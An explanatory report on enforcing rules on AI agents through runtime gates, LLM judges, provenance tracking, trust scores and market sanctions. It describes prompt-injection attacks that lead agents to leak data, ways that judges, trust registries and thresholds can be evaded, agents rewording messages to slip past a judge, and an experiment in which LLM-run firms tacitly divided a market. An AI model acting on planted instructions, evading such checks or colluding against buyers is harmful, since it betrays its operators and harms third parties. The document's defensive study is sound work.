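The blocked payment does not count towards the total, so the last one still goes through. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence. If the agent supplied the date, it could put tomorrow's date on a payment and get a fresh allowance.

"Send nothing after the user has revoked access" is simpler still, because the machine only has to remember whether the user has revoked it.

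### Why "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails

Suppose the agent's first proposed action is a payment. If the gate allows it, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. If the gate blocks it, the gate is not transparent, because the agent might have confirmed the payment at the next step. No gate can avoid this problem, because every gate must decide before there is any evidence about what the agent will do.

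The company can enforce a different rule that gives it much of what it wants. "Make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking the new payment, so at most one payment is unconfirmed at any time. However, one slow confirmation would hold up hundreds of invoices. Applying the rule to each supplier separately would reduce the delay but allow one unconfirmed payment per supplier.

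### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the company doesn't want anything it sends to one supplier to depend on another supplier's confidential prices. The agent writes to a box manufacturer, "We could accept 4.00 per box." The trace records that the agent had earlier read a rival's offer of 3.90, but not whether the offer influenced the message. To find out, the company would have to know what the agent would have written if the rival had asked for 5.00, and the trace of this run doesn't contain that information.

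Rules of this sort are hyperproperties, a term Clarkson and Schneider introduced in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary rule is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect what outsiders observe. In one version, for every trace the system can produce, it must also be able to produce one with the same public events but no secret inputs. A limit on the average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

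Blocking can cause a system to violate some rules. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If blocking removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the system breaks the rule. This cannot happen with a safety property, since removing runs never creates a bad prefix.

A monitor can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that applies to each run separately, such as "Send nothing to the network after reading the file." The program can then send messages only before it reads the file, so they can't contain anything it read there. The rule also blocks harmless messages, including those unrelated to the file. A gate that tracks where data came from can be more selective, blocking only messages that might depend on the file.

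### When an agent should disclose something

Noninterference is often the wrong goal for an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability, which discloses private information to outsiders by design. The paper instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. By this definition, an email that tricks the assistant into sending the calendar is acceptable because an honest meeting request would have obtained it too, but an email that extracts a password reset code is a security violation.

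Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that a simple measure achieves this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor removes every tool that a planted instruction could use, and never gives those tools back. The removal must not come after the reading, because if the agent reads a stranger's email and only then loses its email tool, a planted instruction can take effect in between.

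The theorem applies only if a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, each planted instruction can trigger only one call, and the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. The accounts agent does not meet the first condition if its model chooses each step as it goes. The measure would also stop the agent from paying anyone, because supplier invoices are untrusted content and the agent would lose its payment tool when it read the first one. The theorem covers leaks but not payments that an attacker tricks the agent into making.

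### Tracking where data came from

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form of policy that accounts for such history. It is a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case that ignores the path.

When several agents work together, whether a rule has been broken can depend on the state of the whole organisation. For example, suppose a bank keeps its advisers and its traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may leave the advisory agent holding information from both sides. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, and a gate with access to only one agent's trace cannot detect the problem. This example comes from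 a conceptual proposal that includes no experiments.

FORGE, the gate from the experiments with leaked merger plans, puts part of this idea into practice. It records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. The rule against leaks is one line:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
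```

One rule in FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the company if the action depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules pass the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" from each step to the ones that depend on it, so a message carries them however many steps separate it from the original document. Datalog queries always finish, so FORGE always reaches a verdict.

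FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation as a possible influence on its next output, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. An accounts agent that had read a supplier's invoice and a list of bank details therefore couldn't email anyone outside the company, even to ask about a missing delivery note. On AgentDojo, the gate reduced the completion of ordinary tasks to 62.5%, while a more conventional information-flow policy reduced it to 33.2% with about the same protection.

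FORGE's median decision time in customer-service tests was under a millisecond. But in the experiments with classified files, whole runs took 35 to 104% longer, partly because the model needed extra turns after a block. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on the gate checking every action, as Anderson required, and on accurate records, since a missing arrow in the graph could let a leak through.

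### Agents that run their own commands

Tracking data is harder when the agent can run arbitrary commands, because a short script may read and write dozens of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds back any network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command did, the gate makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

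Tether also attaches a label to every file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, which the gate allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report, and the report's label changes to "sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command, the gate blocks it. The label travels with each copy, so copying the inventory through several temporary files would not get around the block. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contained data from the first, which causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak.

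The policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. An operator can state a general requirement, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file", and prove that the policy meets it. Sistla and colleagues also proved some facts about the policy language, for example that a denied action leaves the stored labels unchanged.

In tests of one policy on two sets of recorded coding tasks, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs in total, Tether blocked every attack in which it could trace all the agent's actions. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The result for attacks excludes those that worked through databases or background programs, and those that harmed the work without moving data anywhere it shouldn't go. An accounts agent paying an invoice for goods that never arrived would be an example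 of the second kind.

### Checking that a required step happened

Some violations are steps that the agent skipped. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a recorded run of an agent that processed dashcam video. The agent estimated how the camera had moved, then used the estimate to pick out moving vehicles and pedestrians. A rule required it to validate the estimate first, but it never did. The final output still passed its format check, because that check covered only the output.

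The accounts agent needs a similar rule: "pay an invoice only after matching that same invoice with a delivery record". The word "same" makes this rule difficult to enforce, because the gate has to connect the invoice number in the payment with the number in an earlier match. If the agent has matched 700 of 1,000 invoices, the gate must still block payment of the other 300.

VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into facts about which files or values each call produced and used. Before the next call runs, it passes these facts and the rule to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true. If they cannot, VIGIL blocks the call and the solver identifies the conflicting facts. VIGIL can also handle rules that require something to happen later, such as a confirmation, but it checks those when the run ends. It can then report that the confirmation is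 missing, but it is too late to prevent the violation.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's logic is exact, so most of the errors probably arise earlier, when software turns written instructions into formal rules and raw tool calls into facts. A hand-written rule about one payment tool is much less prone to such mistakes. Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of agent add-ons distributed by companies including NVIDIA, and confirmed 34 violations. VIGIL cannot observe computation inside a script unless it appears as a tool call.

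### Simple gates can raise task success

Some useful gates need neither a solver nor a graph. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four small checks for an airline's customer-service agent. Each check uses the proposed change and the current database to decide whether to allow the change. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken permit it. Without that check, the airline's tool would cancel any existing booking.

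With these gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but in a smaller test that nobody has repeated. Before the gates were added, 78% of GPT-4o mini's observed failures left the database wrong without any error message, so neither the agent nor the operator had a reason to try again. A rejection with a stated reason gives the agent a chance to correct the mistake.

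The improvement came almost entirely from the cancellation gate, which was correct all 161 times it blocked an action. Another of the four gates was correct only 5% of the time. Operators should measure each gate separately, because a good overall result can hide a gate that mostly blocks actions it should allow. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already checked the rules.

If a gate crashes, this system lets the action through so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate work. That would be dangerous for payments, so a payment gate should block the action if it crashes.

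### Can anyone check the rules themselves?

One badly placed rule can disable a payment limit, as in the sample policy for the accounts agent. Ray proved that no program can determine, for every policy, whether a given rule can ever block anything.

No general method can determine beforehand whether a policy will ever block something, if policies can use two counters that can go up, go down, and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone can write a policy that blocks something only if a particular program eventually halts. A checker that worked on every policy could then determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. A gate can still enforce such a policy at runtime, because it only has to work out the next step.

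The problem becomes solvable under three restrictions: counters can only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one supplier cannot depend on another supplier's counter. Once a counter passes the highest number it is tested against, further increases have no effect, so the checker needs to consider only finitely many values. Because the suppliers do not affect each other, it can examine one arbitrary supplier instead of all of them. The problem is then in PSPACE, meaning the memory needed grows no faster than some power of the policy's length, though checking may still take a long time in the worst case. Daily caps, quotas and revoked access fit within these restrictions, but a rule that restores part of a supplier's allowance after a refund does not, because its counter has to go down.

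Even a complete check of this sort, like *Agenra*'s proofs, covers only the policy as written. Schneider pointed out that "no Send after FileRead" protects the file only if "Send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may lie deep inside the system. Translating a policy from plain English can introduce further errors. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to turn written instructions into Datalog, and warn that it may leave out a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every instruction has a rule and that every rule comes from an instruction. A proof in Lean can catch some of the remaining mistakes, but a person still has to choose what to prove.

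The gate can enforce the payment cap correctly every time and still fail to limit payments as the company intended. If a supplier appears in the register under two names, it has two counters and can receive 20,000 a day. The gate also allows the agent to pay a supplier 10,000 just before midnight and another 10,000 just after, because the payments fall on different days.

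## Rules that depend on meaning: what a fallible judge can promise

Enforcing a payment cap takes only arithmetic, but a company will also want its accounts agent to follow rules such as "send no personal data to outsiders". The gate can check whether the recipient is an outsider by comparing the address with a list of approved ones, but whether the email contains personal data depends on what it means. A program can search for strings that look like bank account numbers, but such a search would miss "your usual driver is off until March after his operation", which discloses an identifiable person's health. It would also flag a large supplier's account number, which usually isn't personal data.

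Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumes that the answers to such questions are known. In practice they come from a judge, a model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule that depends on meaning, and some of its answers will be wrong. Companies also use judges to grade finished work, but a judge inside a gate has to answer before the action takes effect.

### From a score to a verdict

Ray's experiments prompt the judge to rate, as a whole number from 0 to 100, how likely an action is to violate a safety, privacy or similar policy. Dividing that number by 100 gives a score, s. The gate blocks the action if s is at least θ, a threshold the operator chooses. If the email about the driver scores 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

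Such a gate has two error rates:

miss rate = P(s < θ, given that the action breaks the rule)

false-block rate = P(s ≥ θ, given that the action complies)

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. Small choices in the code also matter. Ray's program scores a garbled reply or a refusal as 0.5, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the action and one with a threshold of 0.7 allows it.

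### Judges in Google's and Microsoft's products

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a judge to check an agent's tool calls before they run. The operator writes the rules in plain English, and according to Google Cloud, the judge is a language model that applies them without translating them into a policy language. A gateway intercepts each proposed call and sends it to the judge with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the rules. The judge checks that the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message that includes a reason.

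*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent has one rule, that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. In another case, a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

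A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns that the verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends a dry run before enforcing them. The judge bases its verdict only on the text it receives, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, the operator has to include that date in the agent's instructions. The judge also does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece, so an operator who turns on streaming loses the check.

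Some of Google's sample rules don't need a judge. One prohibits refunds above $75, and a line of ordinary code can enforce that limit without error.

Microsoft announced its own supervision tools on 19 October. The announcement, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), covers the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription and a security system called Project Perception. *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Guardian Agents supervise other agents, while Project Perception reassesses those agents as they work. According to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), the tools can block an agent from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut the agent down.

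A running assessment of an agent could catch patterns that a verdict on one call would miss, such as a sudden burst of emails to new addresses. But the tools still need a risk threshold for intervening, and any threshold will leave some harmless agents above it and some harmful ones below. The Foundry controls that Microsoft presented in November combine fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. That combination suits the rule about personal data, because a fixed rule can check the address and a judge can assess the content.

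### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Suppose a judge sorts the accounts agent's emails to outsiders into three groups.

| Judge's score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 40% of the violations and wrongly blocks 5% of the compliant emails. Blocking medium-scoring emails too lowers the miss rate to 10% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. To reach a 5% miss rate, the gate must also block a random half of the low-scoring emails, which raises the false-block rate to 60%.

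No other rule based on these scores can catch 95% of the violations while blocking fewer compliant emails. A high score is 12 times as common among violations as among compliant emails, a medium score twice as common, and a low score only an eighth as common. Any other rule that caught 95% of the violations would have to let through some emails with higher scores and block more with lower scores, so it would block more compliant emails for each violation caught.

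Each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs of rates form a frontier. No rule, combination of rules or extra layer of software can get below it using the same information. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates.

Better information can lower the frontier. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both versions in a pair had the same call and the same instruction behind it, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that wasn't told the source could only guess which call was unauthorised. When told the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. The extra information helped a judge with 3 billion parameters little. It scored the unauthorised version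 higher in only 15 pairs and gave both versions equal scores in the other 108.

### How well 23 judges did on the same items

Ray also gave 23 judges the same 132 items from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The judges received only the instructions, without the conversation or tool calls. Ray measured how often each judge scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, where guessing gives 50%. The judges' results ranged from 66% to 86%.

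The panel included large commercial models and small local ones, and size did not predict the ranking. None was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters and reached 81%, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 132 test items. The items were also hard to judge without context, since an instruction to transfer money can read the same whoever wrote it.

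Judges did much better on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls. With a target miss rate of 10%, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed about 6% of the violations and wrongly blocked 3% of the compliant calls. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in this set but 46% of those from AgentDojo, and wrongly blocked about 10% of the compliant calls in both. A company should therefore test a judge on its own rule and its own emails before relying on it.

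### How a small miss rate adds up

A miss rate of 5% may look acceptable for one email. But suppose 2% of the agent's proposed actions break the rule, and the judge's errors are independent. The chance of a missed violation at each step is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the chance of at least one in 200 steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

The chance that the judge misses at least one violation is 95% over 3,000 steps, a plausible length for a run through 1,000 invoices. Ray's formula for this chance is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where q is the share of actions that break the rule, β is the miss rate and H is the number of steps. If the errors are not independent, the chance over 200 steps can be lower than 18%, but it cannot exceed 20%, which is 200 times the per-step chance of 0.001.

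A stricter threshold reduces this risk but blocks more compliant actions. One of Ray's simulations uses an imaginary judge whose scores for compliant and violating actions follow two overlapping bell curves. This judge would rank a violation above a compliant action about 96% of the time, which is better than any of the 23 real judges did on AgentDojo. In a run of 200 actions, of which 4 break the rule on average, its frontier is as follows.

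| Miss rate | False-block rate | Compliant actions blocked | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10 | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 38 | 18% |
| 1% | 43% | 84 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 142 | 0.4% |

At a miss rate of 5%, the gate blocks about 42 actions, only 4 of them correctly. An accountant who reviews the blocked actions would find nine out of ten harmless and might well start approving them without reading them, as Kaptein and colleagues fear.

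Applying the exact half of the rule first reduces false blocks. If only 40 of the 200 actions are emails to outsiders, the address lookup settles the other 160, and the judge wrongly blocks about 7 actions instead of 38. The chance of a miss stays at 18%, because the same violations still reach the judge.

### The conformal certificate

An operator can also use conformal calibration to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The judge scores n actions known to break the rule, and the operator sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If the next violation comes from the same source as these examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most k/(n + 1). With 99 examples and k = 10, the gate misses at most 10% of new violations on average.

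Ray extends this to a whole run of H actions. To keep the chance of any miss at or below δ, the miss rate for each violation must be at most δ/H, so the operator chooses:

k = (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down

With 99 examples, 200 actions and a δ of 10%, this gives 0.05, which rounds down to 0. Since there is no zeroth-lowest score, the method sets the threshold below every possible score and the gate blocks everything. The guarantee still holds, because no violation gets through, but the agent can't do any work.

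To raise k to 1, the company would need 1,999 examples of emails that leak personal data, and most companies probably don't have that many. The number is so high partly because dividing by 200 allows for the worst case, in which every action is a violation. If at most 40 actions per run reach the judge, 399 examples are enough. Ray also gives a version that calibrates on complete runs and avoids the division by H, but it requires complete runs that resemble the company's future ones.

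The same thing happened in Ray's own data. AgentDojo has only 35 violations, and each calibration used about half of them. With a target miss rate of 5% for a single action, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% target, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the compliant items. With a 20% target, it missed 14% of the violations, but with so few examples the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

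The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that past and future violations could swap places without changing any probabilities. A company that calibrates on leaked bank details has no guarantee for leaked medical details. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of examples, so a company with an unlucky set could end up with a gate that misses more violations than the guaranteed rate. An attacker can deliberately break exchangeability by adding text that shifts the judge's score.

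### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem and shows something narrower than the announcement suggests.

Every checker leaves some truths about forbidden prompts unproved. One example is the statement that every program that outputs a given forbidden prompt x is longer than n bits. For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. But if n is large enough, no checker can prove it for any of them. If a checker could, a program of at most n bits could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, find a proven case and output that x, which would make the statement about x false.

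But that truth is about a prompt's complexity, and a gate can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that produces it. The search in the proof even assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts. So the theorem doesn't establish that every guardrail has a hole, and a gate that blocks everything has none. The theorem also gives no error rates. Long experience with attacks on language models is a better reason to expect holes in any guardrail that lets useful work through. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for prompts that get through and update the rules makes sense even without the theorem.

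### Why logs of an ungated agent cannot predict a gated one

The frontier and the 18% calculation both assume that the agent's proposals don't depend on what the gate does. But an agent usually reacts to a refusal. The reason in Google's denial message could lead the accounts agent to remove the personal data from an email, or to reword the email so that it still leaks the data but gets a lower score.

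Ray proves that this matters using two hypothetical two-step systems. In both, the first action breaks the rule with, say, 10% probability, and if the gate allows the first action, the second always complies. The judge gives every action the same score. Logs recorded without a gate would look the same for both.

If the operator tolerates no misses, the gate has to block the first action. In system A, the next action always complies, so the gate can let it through. In system B, the next action breaks the rule with 10% probability, so the gate has to block that one too. On average, the gate blocks 0.9 compliant actions per run in system A and 1.8 in system B. The operator cannot determine from the ungated logs which system it has.

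The same limit applies to the dry run that Google recommends. It can show how often the judge is wrong about the calls an agent makes when nothing stops it, but not how the agent responds to a refusal. To learn that, the operator has to run the agent with the gate on, preferably on a test copy of the payment system.

A gate can also block fewer compliant proposals if it keeps a record of its earlier refusals. In another of Ray's small models, a blocked action leads to a second proposal. That proposal breaks the rule 60% of the time if the first one had a high score, and 2% of the time if it had a low score. The second proposal's own score is the same in both cases, so a gate can distinguish them only if it has stored the first score. With the chance of a miss capped at 5%, the best gate with memory blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate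 without memory and 1.14 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold.

### Running the same agent with and without a gate

Ray then tested real agents in AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, with planted instructions meant to divert them. The test included 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. All the models were small and ran locally. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5, and the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7.

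| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25% |
| Lighter gate | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24% |
| Stricter gate | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance. A current frontier model would complete far more of these tasks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about an agent deployed today.

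Much of the blocking did not prevent any successful attacks. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from 26% to 16%. Heavy blocking also did not reliably stop attacks. In a further test on the banking tasks, a gate with Gemma-2-9B as its judge blocked 35% of calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task success fell from 41% to 33%.

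Ray also reran 389 combinations of task and attack and compared the outcomes with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray thinks some attacks succeeded only with a gate on because a refusal can send the agent down a different path, where a planted instruction then works. Some of these cases may be noise, because the models did not give exactly the same output every time.

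## Limiting which agents may take part in a market

A gate controls what one company's agent does, but many agents will deal with agents that other firms run. The company might hire its accounts agent from an outside operator, and its suppliers might use agents to send invoices and negotiate prices. The company cannot put a gate inside a supplier's agent, but the marketplace or payment network the agents use can decide which ones to admit.

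A market can check each agent's identity, require operators to register, and admit only agents that meet certain conditions. It can cap how much a participant spends or how much of a good or asset it holds. It can also suspend or permanently exclude a participant that breaks the rules.

All of these controls depend on identity. A spending limit for each agent does little to restrain an operator with ten agents unless the market can link all ten to that operator. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that agents from different firms may not share an identity provider, an audit system or a way to settle payments. They survey ways to fill this gap with blockchains (shared ledgers that are hard to alter), but concede that a ledger cannot show whether an agent's reasoning is correct.

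### Signed identities

The Agent Mesh package in Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a random identifier and a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. When two agents meet, one sends the other a random number to sign within 30 seconds. It then checks a registry to confirm that the other agent used the right key, is active, and has a high enough trust score. According to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), the score has to come from the registry because an agent could report any score for itself.

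A valid signature proves only that the sender holds the key. To make somebody answerable, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a draft specification from May 2026, ties every agent to a human sponsor. But the draft only requires an email address that contains an "@". It recommends, but does not require, verifying the sponsor before an agent's score rises above the middle tier. One person could therefore register ten agents under ten invented addresses, and the registry's list of agents by sponsor would show ten sponsors with one agent each. A market that relies on spending limits should make verification compulsory.

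Exclusion can also fail because a rule that matches identifiers in one format will miss agents whose identifiers use another. Microsoft warns that the toolkit's versions for different programming languages write identifiers in two formats. Microsoft planned to settle on a single format in version 4.0.

Microsoft's *Agent Marketplace* describes the toolkit's package of the same name as software for finding, installing, verifying and signing plugins, which are extensions that give an agent new functions such as web search. A signature shows who released a plugin and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it works well. Despite its name, the package is not a place to hire agents, so a company that wants to compare accounting agents or agree a price for their work needs other software.

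### A trust score from 0 to 1,000

Agent Mesh gives each agent a score, which places it in one of five tiers. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* suggests what each tier should allow.

| Score | Tier | Typical capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1,000 | Verified partner | Full access, delegating to other agents |
| 700–899 | Trusted | Writing data, access to sensitive data |
| 500–699 | Standard | Reading data, writing non-sensitive data |
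| 300–499 | Probationary | Reading only, with few tools |
| 0–299 | Untrusted | None, or only inside a sandbox |

In the May draft, new agents start at 500. In the guide, they start at 600 with a verified sponsor and 450 without one. An agent needs 700 by default to deal freely with others, so a new agent must first build up its record through restricted dealings.

The score falls while an agent is idle. In the draft, it drops by 2 points for every hour since the last positive signal, to a minimum of 100. An accounts agent that works only at the end of the month would fall from 720 to below 300 in about nine days, and by default a score below 300 triggers the revocation of its credentials. In the guide, the score stays the same for a week and then falls by only 2 points a day, and a trusted agent can't drop below 500. An operator should check which numbers its installed version uses.

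If the toolkit cannot look up a score, the draft requires it to assume 500, which is enough for most actions under the default settings. A failed lookup would help an agent whose real score is 250, even though the same draft generally requires denial when a check fails.

### What raises the score

The score in the draft weights policy compliance and security at 25% each, output quality at 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents at 15% each. The toolkit updates each part with a moving average, so a new signal moves it a tenth of the way towards the signal's value.

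Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* shows where these signals come from. When the operator's code reports a successful task, the toolkit records the maximum score for both compliance and output quality. The tutorial's sample code reports a success whenever a tool call finishes without an error. With that code, every payment the bank accepts would count as evidence of good work, even if the goods never arrived.

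Suppose all five parts start at the midpoint and the agent gets only these success signals. Compliance and quality together make up 45% of the score, so after n calls it is:

500 + 0.45 × 500 × (1 − 0.9^n)

The agent would reach a score of 700, the start of the trusted tier, after 21 calls. The calibration guide allows a gain of at most 50 points a day and requires a week of observation before promotion. These limits slow the agent's rise but don't change what the score measures.

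Rule-keeping alone is poor evidence of quality. In the AGIBenchmark tests, one model followed every process rule but completed no task. Operators can supply better evidence. The tutorial also has a way to record that a reviewer rejected the output, so the company could have an accountant check a sample of reconciliations and report the results. The score would then partly reflect quality.

An agent's score can also change because of what other agents do. In the draft, when an agent causes a serious problem, agents that have dealt with it lose points too, so an honest accounts agent could lose points because a supplier's agent turned out to be fraudulent. Agents can also endorse one another, but these endorsements are unsigned, and Microsoft advises treating them as information rather than proof.

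### An experiment with sellers that divide a market

Agents that each look well behaved can still harm a market together. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues published *Institutional AI*, which tested whether enforced penalties can prevent this. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. They competed in a Cournot market, meaning that in each round both firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose.

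The experiment builds on one from 2024, in which two firms can earn more by dividing the market. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, so buyers pay more and get fewer units than when the firms compete.

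The agents could not send each other messages. They could see the prices, quantities, profits and market shares of the past 30 rounds, and they kept notes on their strategy. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- With no governance, the agents received only these instructions.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms.
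- With enforced sanctions, a separate program looked for signs of coordination in the public market data and penalised the firms.

The sanctions followed a governance graph, a published file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could return to good standing by changing its conduct. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm could not produce for a set period, such as five rounds. The program never changed the quantities an agent chose.

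To measure market division, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two numbers. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's quantities across the two products, divided by their mean. Each was then compared with its value under competition:

excess = (observed − competitive) / competitive

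The two excesses determine a tier from 0 (no evidence of division) to 4 (severe). In the example above, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 under full division. That is an excess of 86%, enough for tier 4.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each regime had 90 runs.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
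|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings.

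Even so, the sanctions did not prevent violations the way a gate does. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Almost a quarter of the runs still ended in tier 3 or 4.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. Under sanctions, each firm received a notice every round with its status and advice on how to recover. This included advice to "diversify across commodities", which is close to what the tiers measure. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have helped separate the two effects. The lower profits don't settle the question, because they partly reflect the fines. The program also looked for the same patterns the researchers used to score the outcome, so if an agent found a way to raise prices without those patterns, both the program and the scoring could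 have missed it.

The market had only two firms, no contracts and no private information. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones might obey a written prohibition more reliably or evade the detector better. Above all, no firm could leave the market and come back under another name.

### When a penalty is large enough

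Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a selfish firm will comply:

p × S ≥ Δπ

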